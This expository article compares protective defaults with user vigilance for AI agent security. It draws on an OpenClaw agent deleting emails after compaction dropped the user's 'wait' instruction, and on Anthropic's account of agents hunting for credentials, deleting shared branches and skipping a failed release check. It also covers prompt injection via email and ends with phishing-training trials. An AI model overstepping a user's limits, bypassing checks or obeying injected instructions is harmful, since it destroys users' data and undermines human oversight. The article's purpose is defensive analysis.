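# Protective Defaults versus User Vigilance in the Security of AI Agents

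## What protective defaults and user vigilance are

Protective defaults and user vigilance are two ways of protecting people from harmful actions on computers. A protective default is a safeguard that applies unless someone deliberately changes it, such as a phone that locks itself after a minute of disuse. User vigilance is protection that depends on a person, trained or not, noticing a danger and acting on it. Nearly every system mixes the two, and the people who design and run computer systems have long disagreed about how much protection should depend on the user. The disagreement now extends to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out steps on a person's behalf through other software, such as reading mail, running commands or making payments.

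An accident from February 2026 illustrates both strategies. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat messages. She asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026), but on the real inbox the agent began deleting emails. Yue saw this on her phone and told it to stop three times in three minutes. The agent kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer. More than 200 emails were lost, according to TechBriefly (2026).

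The cause lay in how such agents work. The model receives a text containing the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. It requests the next step, and ordinary software carries that step out and adds the result to the text. When the text grows too long, the software compacts it by replacing the older parts with a summary. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait. As far as her account shows, only that instruction had been preventing the deletions.

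Either strategy could act just before the first deletion. User vigilance relies on Yue seeing the command on her phone, understanding it and stopping it. She saw it and understood it well enough to type in capitals, but the agent still deleted a couple of hundred messages. Under a protective default, the software around the model holds every delete command until she approves it, or her mail account lets the agent read and label messages but not delete them. Such a rule is outside the text the model reads, so compaction cannot remove it.

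OpenClaw's security guide makes the same distinction. It calls standing instructions to the model "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to settings such as approvals and sandboxes, closed environments that limit which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. In the May 2026 version of the guide, however, the user had to switch sandboxing on, and commands on a trusted single-user machine ran without approval prompts unless the user tightened the settings. That version is later than Yue's accident and does not establish what her settings were. About a day after the accident, OpenClaw's developers (2026) expanded the list of phrases that halt the agent immediately, adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", among others. Yue had typed both, though the release notes do not mention her case. The longer list makes it easier for a watchful user to stop the agent, but someone still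 has to be watching the phone.

### The safeguards in between

An action is one step that an agent asks to take, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. A sensitive action is one that spends money, sends or publishes something, deletes something, or uses private data or credentials. Several safeguards fall between a mail account that cannot delete messages and a user who has learned to be careful. The table orders them by how much they require of the user.

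| Safeguard | In the inbox case | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The agent's access to the mail account does not include deletion | To live with the limit |
| Default with an opt-out | Deletion stays off until the user turns it on in the settings | One decision, ahead of time |
| Automated reviewer | A separate model compares each deletion with the request and blocks the ones that do not fit | To deal with the occasional case that the reviewer hands back |
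| Confirmation prompt | The software pauses and asks whether to delete these messages | A judgement every time |
| Passive warning | A banner mentions that the agent can delete mail, and the work continues | To notice the banner, understand it and step in unasked |
| Training | A course teaches the user to keep an eye on agents | To remember the lesson at the right moment, perhaps months later |

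A hard limit is a safeguard that the user cannot switch off during ordinary work, though people can nearly always get round a limit on a machine they own. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has "hard denies". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the automated reviewer is designed never to approve an action that sends code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

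During 2026, some products, including Claude Code, made the automated reviewer a default instead of an option. This reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. In practice, some decisions still go to a person. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenClaw offers a reviewer that can allow a single low-risk command and otherwise defers to a human.

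Confirmation prompts are hard to classify. A prompt that appears unless someone turns it off is a protective default in form, and it works like one when the user is away, because the action can't proceed until someone answers. But it gives no protection if the user clicks "approve" without reading. Because its value depends on the user's answer, it belongs with user vigilance for most purposes. The usual worry about these prompts is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many confirmation prompts. This is a special case of habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal.

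Training ranges from an annual slide show to embedded phishing training, in which an employer sends staff simulated phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

The table ranks safeguards by how much they demand of the user, not by how well they work. A hard limit on deletion would have saved Yue's messages, but it would also have kept the agent from doing the half of the job she eventually wanted done. The ranking also assumes that each safeguard is on. If a sandbox is off by default, the user must know that it exists, see the need for it and set it up.

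### Why an agent's action can be harmful

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic's engineers in March 2026, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action and illustrates some with incidents from the company's internal log.

The first problem is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Another was asked to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project's code) and issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Overeagerness is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic's announcement of August 2026 gives a clearer example, in which an agent failed to upload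 a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the reviewer blocked the attempt.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets the facts wrong, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy or mistaking someone else's work for its own. When one user wrote "cancel my job", the agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

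In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to turn the agent against its user. An inbox is a natural place to hide them, since anyone can send an email. OpenClaw's developers warn that restricting who may give the agent orders does not remove the danger, because web pages, attachments and emails can also carry instructions.

The last reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice in its own models, though it tested every new one for it.

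Overeagerness commonly leads to overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, and honest mistakes often do too. Yue's accident is clearly overreach, but it fits neither category well, because the agent had lost the part of the request that mattered rather than stretching a vague one. Anthropic chose its examples from its own log to explain a product, so they show what overreach looks like but are little evidence of how common it is.

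The reason behind an action may not matter much to whoever blocks it. As Anthropic points out, the defence in all four cases is to stop the action. The reason matters more to a person keeping watch. An attacker can disguise a harmful request as a routine one. An overeager agent doesn't disguise its requests, but they look routine anyway because most of the requests around them are.

### Two ways for a safeguard to be wrong

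A safeguard can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. (Anthropic's engineers use the statistical names, false-negative rate and false-positive rate.)

Suppose an agent asks to take 100 actions in an inbox, and 10 of them would delete messages the user wants to keep. A safeguard stops 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless actions. Its miss rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and its false-block rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, so a single accuracy figure is misleading. A safeguard that allowed everything would be 90% accurate but have a miss rate of 100%.

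The balance changes when harm is rare. If only 1 of the 100 actions is harmful, the same 10% false-block rate produces about 10 needless stops and at most one useful one. If each stop interrupts a person, that person learns that stops are almost always pointless. Lowering the false-block rate usually lets more harmful actions through, so the designer has to trade one error against the other.

The same rates apply to people, so human and automated approvers can be compared directly. A user who approves every prompt has a false-block rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. Neither rate accounts for severity, so losing a scratch file and losing a year of correspondence each count as one miss.

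### Where the two strategies come from

The classic case for protective defaults comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), written when many users shared one large computer. The paper lists eight principles for designing protection. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless stated conditions permit it, instead of allowing access unless a rule refuses it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

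Their argument depends on how mistakes come to light. An error in a rule that grants permission tends to make the system refuse someone it should admit, which people notice quickly, while an error in a rule that forbids tends to make it admit someone it should refuse, which normal use may never reveal. Yue's weeks of trouble-free testing are a fair modern example of normal use failing to reveal a problem. Another principle on the list is least privilege, which would give a program only the powers its job requires. For example, a mail assistant that suggests deletions does not need the power to delete.

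Saltzer and Schroeder's eighth principle, psychological acceptability, is that interfaces should be so easy to use that people routinely apply protection correctly. In a footnote, they grant that a mechanism the user can deliberately bypass is very useful against mistakes, but they give it "little value in providing protection" against a systematic attack. With AI agents, the agent itself may bypass the mechanism. In one case from Anthropic's log, a software release failed an automatic check, and the agent tried again using an option for engineers that skips the check. OpenClaw's developers guard against one version of this problem by preventing the agent's own configuration tool from rewriting the approval settings.

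By the 1990s, employees seemed to be the weak point in many organisations because they chose poor passwords and wrote them down. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, asked why they did this. They collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank. The interviews suggested that the rules were partly to blame. One employee wrote passwords down because they had to be changed every month, and others resorted to simple words that were easy to guess. Both firms had earlier switched from system-generated passwords to user-chosen ones, which gave employees a skilled task that nobody had taught them to do.

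Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which security departments see users as careless and bring in stricter rules, which take more effort to follow, so users find more ways around them. Most of the people they studied cared about security when they could see a reason for it. The study is small and relies on people's accounts of their own habits, so it is better evidence of what causes insecure behaviour than of how common it is. Adams and Sasse still wanted users to have a role in security. They called for mechanisms that fit people's work, and for users to get training and honest information about threats, because security departments often withheld that information on purpose.

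The emphasis on users gained a slogan in October 2001, when a group of companies, public bodies and nonprofits launched a "Human Firewall" campaign. According to Nextgov's *Human Firewall launches campaign* (2001), the acting chairman was the head of a security company, and the charter members came from the FBI's Infragard programme, Ernst & Young and Merrill Lynch, among others. Charles Wood, who wrote the campaign's manifesto, argued that worsening security proved that the emphasis on technology "is not working". His manifesto asked managers to recognise the part employees, contractors and even volunteers play, and the campaign stressed written policy as well as awareness.

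The "human firewall" metaphor compares an employee to a network firewall, which lets authorised traffic through and rejects the rest. According to a Cisco Press passage, raising awareness is the only way to build a human firewall, because there is always a person somewhere behind the machine.

The slogan is still in use. KnowBe4's *Human Firewall's Guide to Security* (2024), a newsletter for employees, calls people "the last line of defense" because filters are imperfect and attackers try to get round them. The premise is true, but it shows only that something must catch what the filters miss, not how much people catch. Large workplace trials of phishing training have found only small gains. The newsletter's warning signs are threatening language, urgent requests, and unexpected links or attachments, which are signs of a message from a stranger. A delete command from the user's own agent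 may show none of them.

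## Theory: why people stop looking and why defaults stick

A user who knows every warning sign can still miss one by not looking when it appears. Psychologists began to study sustained attention during the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. In a laboratory test by Norman Mackworth, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

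Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in vigilance. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This is a problem for security campaigns, because much of what they do is urge people to be careful.

Psychologists still dispute why tired observers detect fewer signals. Observers may get worse at telling real signals from false ones, demand more certainty before reporting a signal, or stop looking. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some of the apparent decline in telling real signals from false ones comes from the way researchers measure this ability, though they reject the claim that it never declines. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer prompt would help someone who can't tell a harmful command from a harmless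 one, but not someone who isn't reading it.

Real work does not always follow the laboratory pattern. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. False alarms became rarer, and the share of women recalled for more tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%. These experts had long training, set their own pace and chose their own breaks. Each case also required a decision, so the work was more like answering a confirmation prompt than glancing at a phone while an agent works. But the experts were only reading mammograms, whereas people usually hand a job to an agent so that they can do something else.

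### Dangers that almost never appear

People also miss things because those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in a visual search task raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect looks worse at lower rates. Players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

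*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the idea on email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This task is closer to an agent user's situation than a search for shapes is, because participants had office work to do and the attacks arrived as part of it.

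The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets is that those who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that their attention drifts. They interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses, though they don't claim it explains all of it. The question itself may have drawn people's attention back to the task.

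Effort alone does little to fix the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier work, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the person had not looked at. Kunar and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to motivate participants. Falsely telling them that they were missing about 40% of cancers in mammograms reduced misses but increased false alarms. A signed pledge to do their best helped in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. These experiments were small, with 20 untrained participants in each condition, but they are evidence against the strong claim that trying harder never helps.

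Becker and colleagues found that a more dependable remedy was to plant extra targets among the real trials and tell people afterwards where they were. People detected more of the real targets, apparently because they came to expect targets more often. The benefit was mostly confined to targets that resembled the planted ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. An agent's designer could slip fake harmful requests among the real ones, but users would spend time on requests that exist only to keep them alert, and they might not get better at catching new kinds of harmful requests.

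### Trust in something that usually works

An agent's user watches a machine that is mostly right, which can also lead to complacency and automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people who work with automated systems and described complacency as a failure of monitoring that arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a machine's advice, so that a person fails to act when the machine raises no alarm or acts wrongly on its advice.

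Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training, instructions and working in a team do not prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems to how people divide their attention. On their account, it is sensible to shift limited attention away from a reliable machine until the machine fails. Yue's weeks of success on a test inbox would have given anyone the same reason to look away, though she was watching.

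### What attention costs

Economists ask whether looking is worth the trouble. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the effort of following it far outweighs the direct losses it prevents. In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is 6 minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore uses up more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

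The argument that users are rational to skip prompts is strong where the harm is a few lost hours and weaker where it is large, permanent or falls on someone else. The average loss can be small even when one person loses a year's correspondence. A user who skips a prompt may also save time while a colleague loses files that the agent deletes from a shared server.

Inside organisations, the burden of following security rules adds up across tasks. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, propose that managers treat employees' willingness to follow these rules like a financial budget. People comply up to a point, after which compliance falls, so an organisation should spend the budget where it matters most. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measured one. An unnecessary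 prompt about reading a file therefore not only takes time but also uses up some of the patience that a person will need for a later prompt about a payment. The idea fits the vicious circle that Adams and Sasse described, but the budget is a metaphor. Nobody can measure how much is left, so a manager knows that it has run out only when people start working round the rules.

Lorrie Cranor combined many of these difficulties in one scheme in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008). She treats a warning, a policy or a training course as a message that must reach people and change what they do. They must notice it, keep attending to it, understand it, know what to do, believe that it matters, want to act and be able to act. Distractions can draw attention away from the message, and an attacker can block or imitate it. Cranor meant the scheme as a checklist for finding where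 a design is likely to fail, and her first recommendation is to take people out of the loop where software can do the job adequately.

Her list is useful for understanding Yue's accident because it separates vigilance from control. Yue completed every step except the last, being able to act, so more training would have addressed steps she had already completed.

### Why defaults stick

The same reluctance to spend effort favours a protective default, because leaving it alone takes no effort. The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% who stayed donors when they had to opt out and 79% who agreed when they had to choose with no default. The gap between countries was even larger, with about 12% of Germans consenting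 under an opt-in rule and more than 99% of Austrians under an opt-out rule. Actual donations differed much less than consent did, by an estimated 16%, since hospitals and families also affect whether a transplant happens. A default therefore reliably changes the setting, but it affects the outcome only as far as the outcome depends on that setting.

Johnson and Goldstein give three reasons for the effect. Changing a default takes effort, even if only the effort of thinking about an unpleasant subject. People may also read a default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it thought it was best. Finally, a default sets a reference point, so people judge the alternative by what they would give up, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains. All three reasons apply to a default setting that stops an agent from deleting email. The user would have to find the setting, may suppose that the developers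 had a reason for it, and would feel that switching it off means giving up some safety. If the setting were off by default, the same user might see switching it on as giving up convenience.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to turn an even split between two options into three to one in favor of the default. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as advice or as the existing state of affairs. Results varied considerably, and in two studies the default made people less likely to choose that option.

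Researchers disagree about how far to trust such averages. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so published studies tend to exaggerate effects. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and signs of publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and put the corrected average at 0.04, which is close to zero. They also found wide variation, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

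The dispute should lower confidence in the figure of 0.68, and defaults probably stick less in ordinary use than the published studies suggest. But a protective default on an agent depends less on psychology than most nudges do. A reminder to eat vegetables works only if it changes what someone does, while a rule that blocks deletion works for every user who does nothing, including those who never learn that it exists. Psychology still affects how many people switch the rule off, which depends heavily on how often it gets in their way.

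### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent asks to take 1,000 actions in a month and 2 of them are harmful. If the software asks the user about every action and each prompt takes 5 seconds, the user spends about 83 minutes on prompts. Only 0.2% of the prompts concern a harmful action, well below the 1% at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of their targets.

Now suppose an automated reviewer screens the actions first and asks the user to decide only on those it stops. It catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones. On average, it stops 1.8 of the 2 harmful actions (2 × 0.9) and about 5 of the 998 harmless ones (998 × 0.005). The user sees about 7 prompts, and roughly a quarter of them are harmful (1.8 out of 6.8). Reviewing them takes about 34 seconds at the old pace, and would take only about 7 minutes if the user spent a full minute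 on each.

But the user can still approve harmful actions that the reviewer holds. If the user approves half of them, 0.9 go ahead, along with the 0.2 that the reviewer missed. The two checks together stop 0.9 of the 2 harmful actions, a catch rate of 45%, which is half of what the reviewer achieved alone. The catch rates multiply (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) because a harmful action is stopped only if the reviewer holds it and the user then rejects it.

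| Arrangement | Prompts the user sees | Harmful share of prompts | User's time at 5 seconds each | Harmful actions stopped, if the user catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 1,000 | 0.2% | 83 minutes | 50% |
| Reviewer holds, user decides | About 7 | About 27% | 34 seconds | 45% |
| Reviewer blocks, no appeal | 0 | – | None | 90%, with about 5 harmless actions blocked for good |

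The table assumes that the user is equally careful with 1,000 prompts and with 7, a deliberate choice that disadvantages the arrangement with a reviewer and an appeal. Under that assumption, the reviewer saves the user's time but slightly lowers the catch rate. The research on rare targets gives a reason to doubt the assumption. If the user caught 27% of harmful actions among the 1,000 prompts, as the game players did with their rarest items, and 80% among the 7, the total catch rates would be 27% without the reviewer and 72% with it. The 27% for the 1,000 prompts comes from a game, and the 80% is a guess. Only experiments with agents can settle whether people do better with a short list of suspicious actions, and a later section covers those experiments.

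The result also depends on the reviewer's false-block rate. If that rate were 5% instead of 0.5%, the reviewer would hold about 50 harmless actions along with the same 1.8 harmful ones. Only about 3.5% of prompts would then concern a real danger, so the user would again be looking for something rare. When dangers are this uncommon, a reviewer that leaves decisions to the user needs a low false-block rate almost as much as a low miss rate.

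### When should an agent ask?

A designer who keeps the user involved must also choose when to interrupt. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check*, treat this as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked being able to check only at the end. When something was wrong, most of them checked whether the result was right, looked back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from that point.

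The model takes each step to have some chance of being correct and assumes that one error spoils everything after it. Even with a 90% chance of success at each step, a ten-step task comes out right only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If the user last checked at step *i* and the agent next asks at step *j*, the expected time to finish the task, with every step taking equally long to check and redo, is:

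*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + P(no error) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [*d*(*m* − *i*) + *k* + *r*(*j* − *m* + 1) + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time to confirm, *d* the time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake, *k* the time to explain the correction and *r* the time the agent needs to redo a step. *T*\*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*, and the sum runs over every step *m* at which the first error could have occurred. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the next checkpoint that gives the shortest expected time to finish.

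If a 12-step task has an error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. With a check after step 4, it redoes only three. But if the error comes at step 12, the agent redoes one step either way. The earlier check then only spares the user from looking back through the first four steps, which may save less time than the check took. In the model, the agent asks the user to check more often the less reliable it is and the slower it works.

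Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end in a trial with 48 people from a university community. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game, in a simulated environment with planted errors. The intermediate checks cut average time from about 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Nearly all of the gain came from early errors, where time fell by about 29%. Time fell by about 2% for errors in the middle of a task and rose by 4.5% for late errors.

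These results show that well-placed checks can save time, contrary to the complaint that every interruption wastes it. They are weaker evidence about safety. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look, and nobody had to stay alert through hundreds of harmless steps. The model also assumes that the user recognises an error on inspection and that the agent can redo a bad step. The second assumption holds for a misplaced item in a shopping cart, but not for a sent message or a permanently deleted file.

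The unmodified model therefore schedules checks poorly for sensitive actions. It schedules fewer checks as an agent gets more reliable, and it gives a payment no more weight than a click that takes as long to repeat. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding money, risk and emotional burden to the calculation, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

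### The case for relying on users

The best argument for keeping users in charge is that only they know what they want. The same commands to delete 200 emails could be routine tidying for one user and a serious loss for another. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, which had eight participants, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Participants could not say for certain whether that was a mistake, and a separate model that saw only the request and the booking would have had even less information to judge by. In *Moving from a "Human-as-Problem" to a "Human-as-Solution" Cybersecurity Mindset*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2019) argue more broadly that security should stop treating people mainly as a source of failure.

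The argument does not cover every action. Hardly anyone wants an agent to send their passwords to a stranger, so a default can block that without knowing much about the user. Users who know what they want can also state it beforehand, as a setting that the software enforces, and then stop paying attention. The argument is strongest for other actions, where what the user wants depends on the moment and nobody thought to state it in advance.

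A second worry is that protection makes people careless. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by taking more risks, which offset the lives saved. Other economists have disputed the size of the effect. Sawyer and Hancock describe a related "prevalence paradox", in which automation that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the few that remain.

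In the worked example, suppose that an unprotected user stops one of the two harmful actions and lets the other through. With a reviewer that blocks 90% of harmful actions outright, an average of 0.2 get through even if the user stops paying attention. The user would have to give the agent five times as much equally risky work to end up as badly off as before. That could happen, since people who trust an agent may well give it more accounts and bigger jobs. But if the reviewer passes its decisions back to the user, a user who approves everything lets both harmful actions through and is worse off than with no reviewer and some attention. The risk that users become careless is therefore a good reason to avoid defaults that depend on their answers, but a poor reason to avoid defaults altogether.

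Finally, a shared default can fail for everyone at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 users would each independently overlook a hidden instruction 10% of the time. It harms about 100 of them. If all 1,000 rely on the same reviewer and the instruction gets past it, it harms all 1,000. A reviewer that misses 10% of such instructions would do no worse on average if attackers chose them at random, but attackers can try variations until one works and then reuse it. Real users are less independent than the example assumes, since fatigue and the rarity of attacks dull everyone's attention in similar ways, but they do not all fail on the same message on the same day. A hard limit on what the agent can do reduces this danger, because an attacker who fools the reviewer still cannot use a power that the agent lacks.

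Defaults also stick when they are bad. When sandboxing is off by default, as in OpenClaw's May 2026 guide, users tend to leave it off because changing the setting takes effort, they assume the developers knew best, and they are reluctant to give up convenience.

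## Field trials of phishing training in workplaces

Phishing is a good test of whether training can make users more vigilant, because an employer can send thousands of staff the same fake attack and count how many fall for it. Many employers already run these simulations, and embedded phishing training is a multi-billion-dollar industry. The US health department recommends monthly simulations to medium and large healthcare organisations. The University of California, San Diego, urges its staff to "Be a Human Firewall", and its hospital system, UC San Diego Health, has tested whether training helps staff resist phishing.

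### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of a hospital system, from doctors and nurses to office staff. In each of eight months between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent every employee one simulated phishing email, drawn from ten lures. Clicking the link counted as a failure, even if the employee would not have gone on to enter a password.

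The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 for the whole trial. Employees in the control group who clicked a lure saw an ordinary error page, while those in the other four groups saw a training page. Two groups got a static page of advice and two got an interactive exercise with questions. Within each pair, one group got generic material and the other got material based on the email they had just fallen for. Employees received the lures in four different orders, so that an easy lure in one month would not be mistaken for an effect of training.

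Averaged across the lures, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In a model that adjusted for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing (the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing) were 9.5% lower with training, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 13.7%. The benefit is probably real, but small compared with the differences between lures.

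| Subject of the email | Failure rate, control group | Failure rate, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all groups, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the password reset lure to 30.8% for the vacation policy lure. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven lures.

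How useful a 1.7-point reduction in the click rate is depends on the attack. Suppose untrained employees click on 10% of phishing emails and trained employees click on 8.3%. Over 1,000 emails, training prevents 17 clicks, which is useful if each click does separate harm. But an attacker who emails 20 people and needs only one click succeeds 88% of the time without training and 82% with it.

Ho and colleagues also examined the annual security course that every employee must take. With no untrained group for comparison, they looked at how long ago each person had completed the course. Failure rates were about the same for people who had finished it within the past month and people more than a year out of date. Earlier research had suggested that recent learners would do better, since it found that quiz scores improve after such courses and fall back within four or five months. Comparing people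 by time since training cannot detect a benefit that never fades, such as knowing that phishing exists.

### Why so little teaching takes place

Embedded training teaches only the people who click a simulated phishing link. In a typical month of the trial, about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% learned nothing from the exercise, though many of them clicked later.

More than half of all sessions on the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the format, ended immediately. Employees completed only about 24% of sessions. They completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so boredom with repetition does not explain why people left so quickly. Ho and colleagues think the likelier cause is that security is a secondary concern for people who are trying to do something else. In interviews for another study, an employee of a Swiss company said,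 "I closed it as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test."

The few people who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than those who received interactive training without completing it. This is the most encouraging result in the trial, but it may be a selection effect. The hospital system randomly assigned people to receive the exercise, not to finish it, and those who finish may be more careful with email anyway.

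Ho and colleagues give a reason to think some of the gain is learning. If careful people were just more likely to finish, those who finished a static page should have done better too, and they did not. However, completing a static page takes only a scroll and a click, while the exercise requires an answer to every question. Employees completed 33% of generic static sessions but 16% of generic interactive ones, so those who finished the exercise may have been more conscientious than those who finished a static page.

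Even if the whole 19% came from learning and every employee finished the training, a 10% failure rate would fall only to about 8.2%, and the vacation policy's 30.8% to about 26.5%.

### A trial in which training backfired

A larger drawback appeared in an earlier trial. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT for 15 months from July 2019. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. The company randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page after a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). Reading the page was optional.

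The half with training did worse, with 3,593 clicks against 3,087 in the other half and 2,730 dangerous actions against 2,155. As expected, the two halves had similar numbers of people who never fell for an email or fell only once, since a person has to fall once before the training page can have any effect. The gap came from people who fell repeatedly.

A questionnaire suggested an explanation. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some employees may have mistaken the page for a security system that had caught a real attack, which would fit Peltzman's worry that protection makes people careless. But this is only a plausible guess, because just 151 people completed the questionnaire and fewer remembered the page.

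The harm did not recur in San Diego, where all four trained groups did slightly better than the control group on average. But Ho and colleagues found that each additional static session a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing later, after controlling for earlier failures. The company's page in the 15-month study was also mostly static. Static pages may do some harm, or the people who keep landing on them may differ in ways the model did not account for.

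An older trial, *Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014), randomly assigned employees to static training or none. According to Ho and colleagues, it found no significant difference in failure rates over three rounds of simulated phishing. With 1,359 participants, it could easily have missed an effect as small as 1.7 percentage points.

### Reminders, threats and chocolate

If most people close the training page, any benefit must come from something other than its advice. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the different parts of training. In 2021 they sent three simulated phishing emails over about six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and compared nine combinations of training, threats and rewards.

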